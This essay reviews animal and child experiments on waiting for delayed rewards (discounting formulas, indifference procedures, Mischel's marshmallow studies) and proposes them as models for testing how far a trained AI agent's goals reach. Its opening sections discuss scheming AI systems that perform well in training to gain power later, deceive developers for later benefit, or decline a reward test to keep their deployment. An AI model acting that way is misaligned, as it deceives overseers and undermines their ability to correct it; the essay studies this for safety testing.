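# Delay-of-gratification and intertemporal choice experiments as models for testing AI agents

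## Waiting experiments and what they might tell us about AI agents

Delay-of-gratification and intertemporal choice experiments give a person or an animal a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Psychologists and biologists have run them on pigeons, rats, crows, parrots, apes and children, mostly to find out how patient a subject is and what its patience consists of. People who work on AI safety ask a related question about how far ahead an AI system's goals reach. A system that gives something up now and gets more later seems, at first, to have goals about the later time.

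In the simplest version of the design, a pigeon chooses between two keys, small discs that register a peck. Pecking one key gives the bird 2 seconds of access to grain immediately. Pecking the other gives it 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, used these amounts and this delay in part of a larger experiment on whether pigeons would restrict their own later choices.

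The first key is the smaller-sooner option, which gives a small reward after a short delay or none, and the second is the larger-later option, which gives a larger reward after a longer delay. Any choice between outcomes that arrive at different times is an intertemporal choice, whether the outcomes are grain, sweets, money or points in a computer game.

Experimenters run the test in two ways. In delay choice, the subject chooses once and cannot change its mind during the wait. When the pigeon pecks the second key, the first stops working, and the grain comes four seconds later whatever the bird does in the meantime. In delay maintenance, the small reward stays available and the subject must keep declining it. The pigeon version would leave the first key working throughout the four seconds, so the bird could give up at any moment and eat. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*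 (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes two common tests of delay maintenance. In an accumulation task, food piles up within reach until the animal starts to eat. In an exchange task, the animal holds a piece of food and can trade it for something better if it has not eaten it by the end of the delay.

In a delay-choice task, the first peck is the only evidence, because the bird cannot end the wait once it has chosen. A delay-maintenance task yields a series of decisions and lets the experimenter watch how the subject copes with the delay. But it adds a second way to fail, since a subject might prefer the larger reward throughout and still give in.

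The field's vocabulary can prejudge why a subject does or doesn't wait. Miller and colleagues treat delay of gratification as a measure of self-control, which they define as a capacity to suppress immediate drives in favour of delayed rewards. By that definition, a bird that takes the grain available sooner has shown weak self-control. Hayden (2016) reviews the animal evidence in *Time discounting and time preference in animals* and argues that very little of it supports this interpretation. "Waiting" and "not waiting" are safer terms because they describe what the subject does without assuming why.

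### Why put the question to a trained agent

A trained agent is an AI system that learned its behaviour through training, here mostly by reward. The system acts, a scoring process assigns a number to the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that actions that scored well become more likely. Developers influence the agent's aims only indirectly, by choosing what to score, and several different aims can produce the same score.

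*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, gives an example with gold coins. Suppose developers train an agent to collect as many coins as it can within ten minutes. The agent might learn the goal "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes" or the goal "get as many coins as possible over all time". If the reward depends only on the coins it holds after ten minutes, both goals can earn the maximum reward, and the developers cannot tell from the score which one the agent learned.

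The two goals can lead to different behaviour. An agent with the second goal might spend its ten minutes digging a mine that would yield coins in an hour. It would then score badly, and training would discourage whatever made it dig. Carlsmith counts this as the most basic argument against expecting such long-range goals: training exerts no direct pressure towards them, and it penalises them whenever they lead an agent to give up reward that training does count. But the agent avoids the penalty if training offers no chance to dig, or if it understands that it is in training and collects coins for now to preserve its goal for later. Good scores in training are therefore compatible with both goals, and the developers need another way to tell which one an agent has.

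Developers have reason to want a test of how far into the future an AI agent's goals extend. An agent that wants only reward in the next ten minutes has little to gain from deceiving them about what it will do next month, while one that wants reward over all time may have a great deal to gain. Carlsmith uses the word "schemers" for systems that perform well in training in order to get power later. He put his subjective probability of this outcome at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* illustrates the difference with a proposed test in which developers honestly offer an AI system control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. In theory, a system that cares only about present reward would accept, which would reveal its motive. A schemer would have a reason to decline, because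 it might lose its deployment by misbehaving.

### Episodes, horizons and sacrifices

Distinguishing a goal that stops where training stops from one that goes further requires defining where training stops. This stretch of time is usually called an episode, but the word has two meanings. In everyday use, an episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which the developers give a reward. Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode" and distinguishes it from the "incentivized episode", which is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the agent for ignoring the consequences. From here on, "episode" means the incentivized episode.

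Carlsmith gives the example of a training run that lasts from 1 January to 1 July. The episode cannot be longer than six months, because no adjustment to the agent depended on what its actions caused more than six months later. But if every reward depends only on the ten minutes after an action, the episode is ten minutes long.

An episode can be longer or shorter than the period developers label as one. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point of reward for itself or pass 10 points to the agent that acts the next day, in a setup where developers call each day an episode. Whether training teaches the agent to keep the point or pass on the ten depends on the training algorithm, and if it teaches the agent to pass them on, the real episode is longer than a day. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, an agent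 that does a piece of work and then receives a separate reward for checking it for mistakes goes through two episodes, even in one unbroken session, while several sessions that contribute to one shared reward form a single episode.

A goal's time horizon is how far into the future an agent pursuing it tries to affect outcomes. The coin collector with the first goal has a ten-minute horizon, and the one with the second has an unlimited horizon. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why an AI system might come to care about more than its training rewards, uses "episodic myopia" to describe a model that cares only about what happens in the current training episode. The developers want to know whether the horizon of the agent's goal extends past the current episode.

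People also use "time horizon" for the length of task an AI system can complete, which is a different quantity. An agent might be able to carry out a month of engineering work while caring about nothing beyond its score at the end of the month, or it might manage only a few minutes of useful work at a stretch but do it for the sake of something years away. Carlsmith separates these two quantities in his discussion of long training. Month-long episodes directly pressure an agent to care about consequences within the month, but not about anything later. Developers could also try to instil a long-range goal with short episodes, by rewarding behaviour they think likely to raise a company's profit in a year's time.

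Still, the length of an agent's tasks is probably related to the horizon of its goals. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training on long episodes makes an agent somewhat more likely to have goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets practice in reasoning about distant consequences, though he describes part of this view as a hazy intuition that he cannot justify. Task length might therefore be weak evidence about a goal's horizon, but it can't replace a test of that horizon.

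Such a test looks for reward sacrifice, which means giving up reward now in a way that brings about a better outcome later. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a small example and likens it to the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or a larger one for waiting. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns it 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 points in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode presses, because 1 is more than 0, while one that counts both episodes equally refrains, because pressing gives a total of −9. More generally, if the agent gives the next episode a weight of *w*, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full), pressing is worth 1 − 10*w* to it, and it refrains whenever *w* is above one tenth.

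Parents tend to be pleased with a child who holds out for the second marshmallow, but in this example waiting is the undesirable choice. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses how to build agents that reliably press the button, because an agent that refrains is giving up reward in this episode for reward in another. An agent disposed to make that trade might also deceive its developers now for a later benefit. Researchers have since given small reinforcement-learning agents choices between sooner and later rewards, and have used questionnaires to present such choices to language models, as in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026).

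### From the choice to the goal

Suppose that an agent does refrain, or that the pigeon pecks the second key. It is tempting to conclude that the subject was looking ahead. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The agent gave up reward now.
2. More reward came later, as a result.
3. So the agent gave up the first reward for the sake of the second.
4. So the agent's goals reach at least as far as the second reward.

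The first two steps are that the pigeon could have had 2 seconds of grain but did not take them, and that its peck on the other key caused the 4 seconds of grain that followed. An experimenter can establish both by building the apparatus properly and keeping a record. Together they amount to reward sacrifice, which is why the definition above includes the choice's effects but not the agent's intention.

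The dispute in research on animals and children is over the third step, which goes from what happened after the choice to what explains it. Saying that a bird waited "for the sake of" a larger helping claims more than saying that it waited "before" getting one. It implies, for instance, that the bird would have pecked the other key if no larger helping had been coming. One can test this by removing the later reward and seeing whether the waiting stops. *Waiting for a better possibility*, a study of jays, includes a similar control condition, in which the bird can see the delayed food but can never get it. A jay that had merely learned to hold off eating would also hold off in that condition.

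The fourth step is safer than the third but supports a weaker conclusion than people may want. If the pigeon did wait for the sake of the grain, the trial shows that its goals reach 4 seconds ahead, but not whether they reach 5 seconds or a day ahead. For a trained agent, whether the later reward falls within the training episode matters as much as how far away it is. Training rewards an agent for giving up a point in the first minute of a ten-minute episode to gain five in the last minute, and both coin collectors would do it. Only a later reward that falls outside the episode can distinguish them.

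Taking the small reward is also poor evidence that a subject lacks long-term goals. The subject may have goals that extend well beyond the large reward, but have judged that reward unlikely to arrive or not worth the wait.

### Five accounts of the pigeon

Researchers have explained waiting, and the failure to wait, in five main ways.

- On the discounting account, a reward is worth less to a subject the further off it is, so the pigeon waits if 4 seconds of grain, marked down for the 4-second delay, is still worth more to it than 2 seconds of grain now.
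- On the self-control account, a subject can prefer the larger reward and still fail to hold out for it, so a pigeon that waits has held back an impulse towards the nearer grain and a pigeon that does not wait may have given in to one.
- On the expectation account, waiting depends on how likely the subject takes the later reward to be, so the pigeon waits if its experience with the apparatus leads it to expect that the grain will come.
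- On the reward-rate account, a subject favours the option that seems to bring the most reward per unit of time over many trials, so the pigeon's choice turns on how long a whole round takes, and on whether the bird allows for the pause between eating and the next trial.
- On the learned-strategy account, waiting is a response that earlier rewards have strengthened, so the pigeon may peck the second key because pecking there has paid off before, with no regard to grain 4 seconds ahead.

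The accounts can all be true, since a bird may discount later grain and also doubt that it will come. But they have different implications for the third step of the inference. If the bird waits, the step holds under both the discounting and self-control accounts. If it pecks early, that is a sign of what it values under the discounting account, but under the self-control account it may be a failure to act on what it values. Under the expectation account, the step holds for a bird that waits as long as it expects the grain. A refusal to wait is then very hard to interpret, because a bird that distrusts the apparatus behaves just like one that is indifferent to the future.

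On the reward-rate account, a bird waits in order to eat the most over a whole session, so the period that matters to it may be much longer than 4 seconds. Hayden argues that an animal could follow this strategy and still peck for the small reward, because it doesn't fully account for the post-reward delay, the time between receiving a reward and the start of the next trial. If he is right, some of the animals that look most impatient are trying to do well over the long run but miscalculating how.

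Only the learned-strategy account fully contradicts the third step. It also fits a trained agent most closely, because training by reward strengthens whatever behavior has earned reward. An agent may have met thousands of tasks in which an early loss led to a later gain within the same episode. If pressing a button would lose it 10 points in the next episode, the agent might not press it, because the choice resembles those tasks. That one choice would look the same as the choice of an agent that wanted the later points.

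## Waiting as a measure of how later rewards are valued

A pigeon that chooses 2 seconds of grain now over 4 seconds of grain after a wait values the later grain no more than the immediate grain. If twice the grain is worth twice as much, the delay has reduced the value of the larger helping by at least half. On the discounting account, an experimenter who varies the amounts and delays over enough trials can work out the bird's discount function, which gives how much a reward is worth now as a function of its delay.

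The account is strongest if this function describes the subject and not just one particular test. In that case, the function should stay much the same from month to month, be similar when estimated by different methods, and predict choices that were not used to estimate it. Waiting would then measure how the subject values later rewards, and the claim that the bird waited for the sake of the later grain would need little further argument.

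The underlying model, now called discounted utility theory, comes from economics. *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the future?* (Kalenscher and Pennartz, 2008) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937. In this model, a person values a future outcome by multiplying its utility, meaning how much satisfaction it will bring when it comes, by a weight that depends only on how far off the outcome is. The formulas that psychologists use most often replace utility with the amount of the reward.

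Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, give the two standard formulas. *A* is the amount of the reward, *D* its delay, *V* its value now, and *k* a number that fixes how steeply value falls:

- Exponential discounting: *V* = *A* × e^(−*kD*)
- Hyperbolic discounting: *V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Suppose a pigeon is exactly torn between 2 seconds of grain now and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait. The wait has halved the value of the larger helping, which makes *k* 0.25 per second in the hyperbolic formula and about 0.17 in the exponential one. The two formulas then value the same 4 seconds of grain as follows, in seconds of immediate grain:

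| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 4 seconds | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 seconds | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under the exponential formula, the grain loses about 16 per cent of its remaining value with every second of delay. Under the hyperbolic formula, it loses 20 per cent in the first second but only 6 per cent in the thirteenth. As *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* explains, this falling rate of loss allows for preference reversal, where a subject prefers the larger-later option when both are far off but the smaller-sooner one when it is close. Preferences do not reverse in this way if the rate of loss is constant.

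### Finding the point of indifference

A single choice shows only which option the subject prefers. To measure how much the subject values an option, the experimenter needs the indifference point, the amount or delay at which the subject chooses the two options equally often. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur published the adjusting-delay procedure, a way to find this point with pigeons. *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task* describes the procedure as widely used.

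Only the delay to the larger reward changes. The size of that reward and the smaller-sooner option stay the same. Trials come in blocks of four. In the first two, only one key works at a time, so that the bird samples both options. In the other two, it chooses freely. If it picks the larger-later option both times, that option's delay increases by a small step, such as a second. If it picks the smaller-sooner option both times, the delay decreases by the same step. If it picks each option once, the delay stays the same. After many blocks the delay settles around one value, which the experimenter takes as the indifference point.

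*Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings* used a procedure of this type, with up to 16 blocks a day. The birds chose between one food pellet after 1 second and five pellets after a delay that varied. Suppose the delay settled at 25 seconds for one starling. The two options would then have equal value, so the hyperbolic formula gives 1/(1 + *k*) = 5/(1 + 25*k*), and *k* is 0.2 per second.

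The exponential formula would also yield a *k* from that one result, so distinguishing the formulas requires a second indifference point. If the experimenter now makes the starling wait 2 seconds for the single pellet, the hyperbolic formula with *k* at 0.2 puts the new indifference point at 30 seconds, and the exponential formula puts it at 26. Each extra second of delay to the small reward adds 1 second to the indifference point under exponential discounting, while under hyperbolic discounting it adds a number of seconds equal to the ratio of the large reward to the small one, here five. With a series of indifference points, the researcher fits *k* by finding the curve that passes closest to them.

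The procedure only requires the subject to make choices, so it also works on software. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* applied a modified version to a simulated learning agent to find the delay at which the agent split its choices evenly over 300 trials. The slope matched the ratio of the two rewards, as the hyperbolic formula requires.

An experimenter can also fix the delays and adjust an amount. In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur had pigeons choose between a varying amount of food after half a second and 3 seconds of access to food after a range of longer delays. Delay had similar effects under both methods, as one would expect if both measured the same function.

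### Twenty-seven choices about money

Researchers cannot run hundreds of month-long trials on one person, so human studies mostly describe the rewards and delays in words. The best-known set of such choices is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire by Kris Kirby and colleagues, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. It is short enough to add to studies of quite different subjects. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* used all 27 items in a study of blood sugar, and *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* used nine of them with patients who had been under anaesthesia.

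Each item has a break-even *k*, the discount rate at which a hyperbolic discounter would value both sums equally. For "$55 today or $75 in 61 days" this is 0.006 per day, as it is for $19 today against $25 in 53 days and $40 today against $55 in 62 days. The 27 items form nine such groups of three, with break-even rates from 0.00016 to 0.25. One item at the lowest rate offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, and only a very patient person would wait. One at the highest offers $11 today or $30 in 7 days, and only a very impatient person would take the $11.

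Researchers score the answers by finding where a person switches between taking the money now and waiting. Someone who takes the $55 today must have a *k* above 0.006. If the same person waits at the next step up the scale, where the break-even rate is about 0.016, their *k* lies between the two, and the usual estimate is the geometric midpoint, about 0.01 per day. Researchers generally do this separately for small, medium and large sums and then average the results, as in *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*. People whose answers are too inconsistent get no score. The blood-sugar study excluded anyone whose choices were less than 80 per cent consistent.

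### Seconds for monkeys, months for people

In the hyperbolic formula, a reward loses half its value when the delay reaches 1/*k*, so a person with a *k* of 0.01 per day values $100 in 100 days the same as $50 today. Rats and monkeys discount delayed rewards much faster. *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails* reports a *k* of about 0.08 per second for rats, so food loses half its value in about 12 seconds. The fitted rates for the three monkeys in *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* imply that a reward lost half its value in 3 to 6 seconds.

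The monkeys were also an exception in the shape of their discount curve. The exponential formula fitted better in 85 per cent of cases, though only slightly. Basile and Toplak tested 99 university students and found the reverse, as had much earlier work on people.

Their students also showed the magnitude effect, discounting large sums less steeply than small ones. The choices involved either $100 or $10,000, at delays from one month to 25 years. A student's *k* for $100 correlated only moderately (0.46) with the same student's *k* for $10,000. A single discount function per person is therefore a simplification, because the function has to depend at least on the amount at stake.

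The monkeys sat through every delay, whereas people answering a questionnaire only read about the delays, so the gap between monkeys and people may reflect the method rather than a difference in foresight. In *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the same people both kinds of test to separate the effect of method from that of species.

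Sixty-three students in Shanghai took part in five sessions. In the first task, they chose between 4 coins immediately and a later offer signaled by a tone. A higher pitch meant more coins and slower pulsing meant a longer delay, which the students had to learn by trial, much as a rat would. If they chose the later offer, they watched a clock run down before they could collect. In the second task, written offers replaced the tones, but the students still waited out the delays, which were in seconds. In the third task, the written delays were in days, so nobody waited in the laboratory. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out on the date it specified.

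Students who were impatient in one task tended to be impatient in the others. The correlation between individual discount rates was 0.79 between the two tasks with delays in seconds, 0.61 between the written tasks in seconds and days, and 0.40 between the tone task and the task in days. Lukinova and colleagues conclude that people have a stable time preference that different methods can measure.

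The rates themselves, however, differed greatly between tasks. On average, the coins lost half their value in about 33 seconds when the students sat through written delays, and in about 52 days when the delays were in days. The same people thus looked nearly as impatient as rats in one task and like ordinary savers in another. Lukinova and colleagues still found a gap of about four orders of magnitude after adjusting for the different sums at stake. A follow-up group treated 7 days and 1 week as roughly the same wait, so the students were not simply reading the number and ignoring the unit. Part of the reason for the gap may be that sitting and watching a clock is unpleasant in itself, while waiting for a payment due in a month is not.

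Newer evidence also casts doubt on the common trait. George, Moll and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, tested 226 people online. In one task they chose between a few points after 1 second and 12 points after up to 16 seconds, and sat through the delays. They also answered 12 hypothetical questions about delayed rewards. The correlation between the two measures was −0.05, and the sample was large enough to rule out a true correlation stronger than 0.20 in either direction. *Experience Matters* likewise found no correlation between tasks with real waits and scores on Kirby's questionnaire.

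The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. The Shanghai tasks shared a layout, blue and yellow circles, and an immediate offer of 4 coins. When another 25 people did the written tasks with a plain text display and key presses, the correlation between tones and written seconds was 0.42 instead of 0.79, so some of the agreement in the main experiment probably came from the shared format. George and colleagues compared tasks with little in common, one paying points and the other paying nothing, and found no agreement. Both studies are compatible with a tendency that carries over between similar tasks, but George and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a general level of patience that any delay test would reveal.

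### What a good fit leaves open

Even within one task, inferring a preference from a fitted curve requires an extra assumption. The formulas treat $100 as exactly twice as good as $50, but Kalenscher and Pennartz note that economists generally believe each additional dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year, and also between $25 now and $100 in two years. Ann's satisfaction is proportional to money, so a year's delay takes away half of a reward's value for her. Ben's satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum. He values $50 at 7.07 units and $100 at 10, so a year's delay takes away only 29 per cent of a reward's value for him. Two years take away half, leaving 5 units, which is what $25 is worth to him. Ann and Ben will give the same answers at every delay, so a researcher can't learn from such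 questions that Ben cares more about the future. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to measure how each of them values different sums at the same delay.

The same problem arises with pigeons. A bird that is nearly full after 2 seconds of grain gains little from another 2, so it might peck the key for the smaller reward even if it hardly discounts later rewards.

Curved utility changes how steep the discounting seems, and mistakes can change the shape of the curve. Suppose someone discounts exponentially, by 4 per cent a month, but finds the sum hard to do and gives an answer halfway between the right one and 50 per cent of the later payment. For a delay of one month, the right answer is 96 per cent and the person says 73. For seven years, the right answer is 3 per cent and the person says 27. Read as preferences, these answers imply a yearly discount rate of 98 per cent over the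 short delay and 17 per cent over the long one, when the true rate is 39 per cent throughout. This looks like hyperbolic discounting but is entirely due to the person's crude way of guessing.

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024; published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2025) tested whether something like this happens. Participants valued delayed payments, such as "$50 in 12 months", and immediate payments, such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 per cent of the remaining sum. The immediate payments had a correct value, about $31 in this example, but people undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. The implied yearly discount rate fell as the number of steps grew, and the fall was 86 per cent as strong as the one for real delays.

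The same people tended to go wrong in both settings, with answers to matching questions correlating at 0.34 across 500 people. In a separate experiment, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some questions. The discount rate fell only a tenth as much among decisions that people were certain of and repeated consistently as it did among the rest. Writing the sums or dates as arithmetic problems, with a time limit, made choices more hyperbolic.

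Most of these choices about delay were hypothetical, but an experiment with real food-delivery vouchers found the same link between uncertainty and hyperbolic choice. The results mainly help explain why the measured discount rate falls with delay, and don't settle how much people discount overall. They are also specific to people doing calculations with described sums of money. A pigeon that has experienced hundreds of delays isn't doing such calculations, although uncertainty about whether the food will come, or sensitivity to the amount of food per unit of time, could make its choices hyperbolic too.

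Other economists have questioned whether people compute a discounted value at all. Marzilli Ericson, White, Laibson and Cohen argued in *Money Earlier or Later?* (2015) that simple heuristics explain such choices better than delay discounting does. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, which would be surprising if their choices simply reported their tastes. The muted response to a changing quantity also appears outside choices about time. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) cites work that found it in more than 30 experiments, where it accompanied people's doubts about their own answers.

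A close fit is also weak evidence for a discounting formula, because the formula may fit well by being flexible enough to match almost any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares formulas that have the same number of adjustable parameters and finds that some can fit many more patterns of choices than others. For example, the constant sensitivity formula can describe both people who grow less impatient over longer delays and people who grow more impatient, while the hyperbolic formula can describe only the first group.

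A fitted curve also cannot show how far ahead an agent's goal extends. Neither formula ever reaches zero, so *k* measures how steeply value falls over the tested delays, but not the delay beyond which the agent places no value on rewards. The coin collector with the ten-minute horizon, for example, would always wait if offered one coin now or two coins after 1, 4 or 8 minutes. The best-fitting *k* would be zero, which would imply that the agent values coins next year as much as coins today, even though it does not value next year's coins at all.

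### Stability and prediction

Defenders of the discounting account can reply that fitted rates behave like a real property of the person because they are fairly stable over time. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* (Arfer and Luhmann, 2017) summarises the earlier evidence. Rates measured a year apart correlated at 0.71 in one study, and rates measured six weeks apart correlated at 0.64 in another. In a third, people facing identical choices a year later decided the same way 73 per cent of the time. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes the one-year correlation as similar to that for personality traits. Some correlations are lower, such as the 0.51 that *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports for 97 people who took Kirby's questionnaire twice.

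Rats are consistent too. In *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats*, the rats' first scores accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in their second, though the group became more impatient between the two rounds.

Discount rates also correlate with behaviour outside the laboratory. *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* pooled 47 comparisons covering 5,393 people and found that those with addictions such as gambling discounted more steeply than others, by 0.76 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an addiction would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen person without one about 70 per cent of the time.

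We can still infer little about any one person from a difference of that size between groups. Arfer and Luhmann gave 181 people several tests of time preference and tried to predict ten kinds of behaviour, including smoking, exercise and credit-card debt. Unlike most earlier researchers, they checked the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. Accuracy was close to zero. In a national survey of 7,127 people and 40 kinds of behaviour, discounting was significantly related to many of the outcomes but predicted them poorly.

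Retest results support the claim that the tests measure something stable, but a stable habit of guessing could produce the same results as a stable preference. Someone who avoids extreme answers this year will probably avoid them next year too, and would get a similar *k* both times.

A better test is whether the discount function also predicts a different kind of decision about time, and in animals it has predicted these decisions poorly. A foraging animal has to decide how long to keep feeding from a dwindling patch before moving to a fresh one. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that earlier attempts to predict these decisions from discount functions fitted to choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later food had failed. The animals typically came closer to the best long-run intake when foraging than those choices would suggest.

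## Waiting as a measure of self-control

Suppose a girl says she would rather have a marshmallow than a pretzel, starts waiting for the marshmallow, and after a minute rings a bell to get the pretzel instead. On the discounting account, ringing the bell shows that a pretzel now was worth more to her than a marshmallow later. On the self-control account, she may have preferred the marshmallow the whole time and found the waiting too hard. *The skill of self-control* describes such cases as a conflict between a commitment, such as an intention or a judgement about what is best overall, and a temptation, a desire or urge to act against it.

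A discount function doesn't easily explain why she would start waiting and then stop. Suppose the marshmallow is worth two pretzels to her, she discounts hyperbolically with a *k* of 0.1 per minute, and she knows the wait will last 5 minutes. At the start, the marshmallow is worth 2/(1 + 0.5), or 1.33 pretzels, which is more than the one pretzel she could have now, so she waits. After 4 minutes it is worth 2/(1 + 0.1), or 1.82 pretzels. Her reason to wait grows with every minute, so if it was enough to make her start, it should keep her going.

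Children often start waiting and then give up. In the best-known experiments, they didn't know how long the wait would last, so some may have given up because they came to doubt that it would end soon. But the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues at Stanford University found that they could greatly change how long children waited without changing the treats or what they told the children about getting them.

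### Treats in view and out of view

In *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, Mischel and Ebbesen (1970) tested 32 children at Stanford's nursery school, with a median age of four and a half. The experimenter taught each child to call him back into the room by eating a tiny piece of pretzel, and they practised this four times. He then lifted a cake tin to reveal two animal cookies and five larger pretzels, and asked which the child liked better. The child could have the preferred snack by waiting until he came back by himself, but would get the other one if they called him back. He asked three questions to check that the child understood, then left for up to 15 minutes.

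The popular version of the test offers one marshmallow now or two later. Mischel's early experiments offered two different snacks, so the reward for waiting was a preferred snack rather than a bigger helping.

Mischel and Ebbesen varied which snacks stayed on the table during the wait, with eight children in each group.

| Snacks left in view | Average wait in minutes | Children who waited all 15 minutes |
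|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.29 | 6 of 8 |
| Less preferred only | 5.72 | 2 of 8 |
| Preferred only | 4.87 | 2 of 8 |
| Both | 1.03 | 0 of 8 |

They had expected children to wait longer with the preferred snack in view, because seeing it would remind them what they were waiting for and perhaps make them more confident of getting it. Because the signal for ending the wait was a piece of pretzel, they repeated the two extreme conditions with a desk bell as the signal and 12 children in each group. In the repeat, the average wait was 8.9 minutes with the snacks out of sight and 3.09 minutes with both in view.

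Mischel and Ebbesen's explanation was that looking at something you want and can't have is frustrating, which makes the wait more unpleasant. The children who lasted often behaved as if they were trying to avoid this frustration. They covered their eyes, sang, talked to themselves and invented games with their hands and feet, and one fell asleep.

Mischel and Ebbesen also considered whether a snack loses its appeal when a child looks at it for long enough. If so, children who could see only the less preferred snack should have found it easier to resist and waited longer, but they waited about half as long as those who saw nothing. Part of Mischel and Ebbesen's argument relies on the similar waits in the two groups that saw one snack. That comparison is weak because, with eight children per group and such variable waits, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of several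 minutes.

### What the children thought about

A child who can't see the snack might still be thinking about it. In *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*, Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972) tried to influence what children thought about while they waited. The snacks were now a marshmallow and a pretzel stick, and the child could ring a bell to end the wait.

The first of their three experiments had five groups of ten children. Three groups waited for the treat they preferred, with both treats in view. On average, children with nothing to distract them waited less than a minute, those with a Slinky (a toy spring) waited 8.59 minutes, and those whom the experimenter had encouraged to think of anything fun waited 12.12 minutes. None of the children without a distraction waited the full 15 minutes, but four of those with the toy and six of those encouraged to think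 of something fun did.

The other two groups got the same toy or the same suggestion about fun thoughts, but the experimenter offered them no treat for waiting. They could ring the bell whenever they wanted him back, and on average they did so within about a minute. These groups are the control needed for the third step of the inference. The toy and the fun thoughts alone did not keep children in the room, so the children in the first three groups who stayed were staying for the treat. The short waits also count against the idea that children took the suggestion to think of fun things "for as long as you want to" as a hint to stay.

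In the second experiment, with the treats still in view, six children encouraged to think of fun things waited 13.33 minutes on average. The ten encouraged to think of sad things and the ten encouraged to think about the marshmallow and the pretzel gave up much sooner, about as soon as children given no instructions. A distraction therefore seems to help only if it is pleasant, which fits the idea that children give up because the wait is unpleasant.

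In the third experiment, the treats were in a cake tin under the table, out of sight. Eight children encouraged to think about the treats waited 0.78 minutes on average, and none lasted more than two minutes. Four with no instructions averaged 12.86 minutes, and four encouraged to think of fun things averaged 14.48. Thinking about the hidden treats therefore made waiting about as hard as looking at them would.

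Mischel and colleagues concluded that waiting has two stages. A child first decides whether to wait, which depends on how much the child wants each treat and whether the child expects to get the better one. The child then has to get through the wait, which depends mostly on keeping attention away from the treats. Their results are about the second stage. The researchers saw children stop themselves on the way to the bell, recite the rule aloud and go back to a game, as though checking now and then what they were waiting for.

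Children of this age do not seem to know that hiding the treats would help. Just before the wait, an experimenter offered 29 other children a cover to put over the treats, some irrelevant objects or an empty spot on the table, and they chose more or less at random. Some children may therefore fail to wait because they lack a technique rather than because they care little about the marshmallow.

These results make an early ring of the bell hard to interpret. Mischel and colleagues assigned the children to groups at random, so the groups should have been similar in how much they wanted the marshmallow and how steeply they discounted later treats. Yet the groups' average waits ranged from under a minute to more than 12 minutes. An experimenter who saw only the undistracted group might wrongly conclude that four-year-olds care about nothing beyond the next minute.

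A defender of the discounting account can reply that waiting is unpleasant and that thinking about food makes it more so. The child who rings the bell would then be acting on her preference at that moment, which is for a pretzel and an end to the frustration. The experiments can't rule this out, because they record which treat a child preferred before the wait but not which she preferred as she reached for the bell. But the account would need a separate measure of how unpleasant the wait was. Without one, its defender can assume whatever level of unpleasantness fits the data, and the account makes no testable predictions.

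### Pigeons in the children's task

Grosch and Neuringer (1981), in *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm*, gave pigeons a version of the same test. If the bird waited until the trial ended, it got the food it preferred. If it pecked a key before then, the trial ended and it got a less preferred food. The experimenters varied whether the food was present, whether the bird had something else to do, what it could see during the wait, and its earlier experience. They wrote that the results "paralleled the results obtained by Mischel with human children". According to the summary in *How do African grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus) perform*, the pigeons did better when they couldn't see the food or had a second key to peck, and worse when the food was made more conspicuous.

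Pigeons show these effects too, so the effects don't require language or any understanding of one's own weaknesses. But the same process may not be at work in both species, because at least two simpler processes could produce the pigeons' results.

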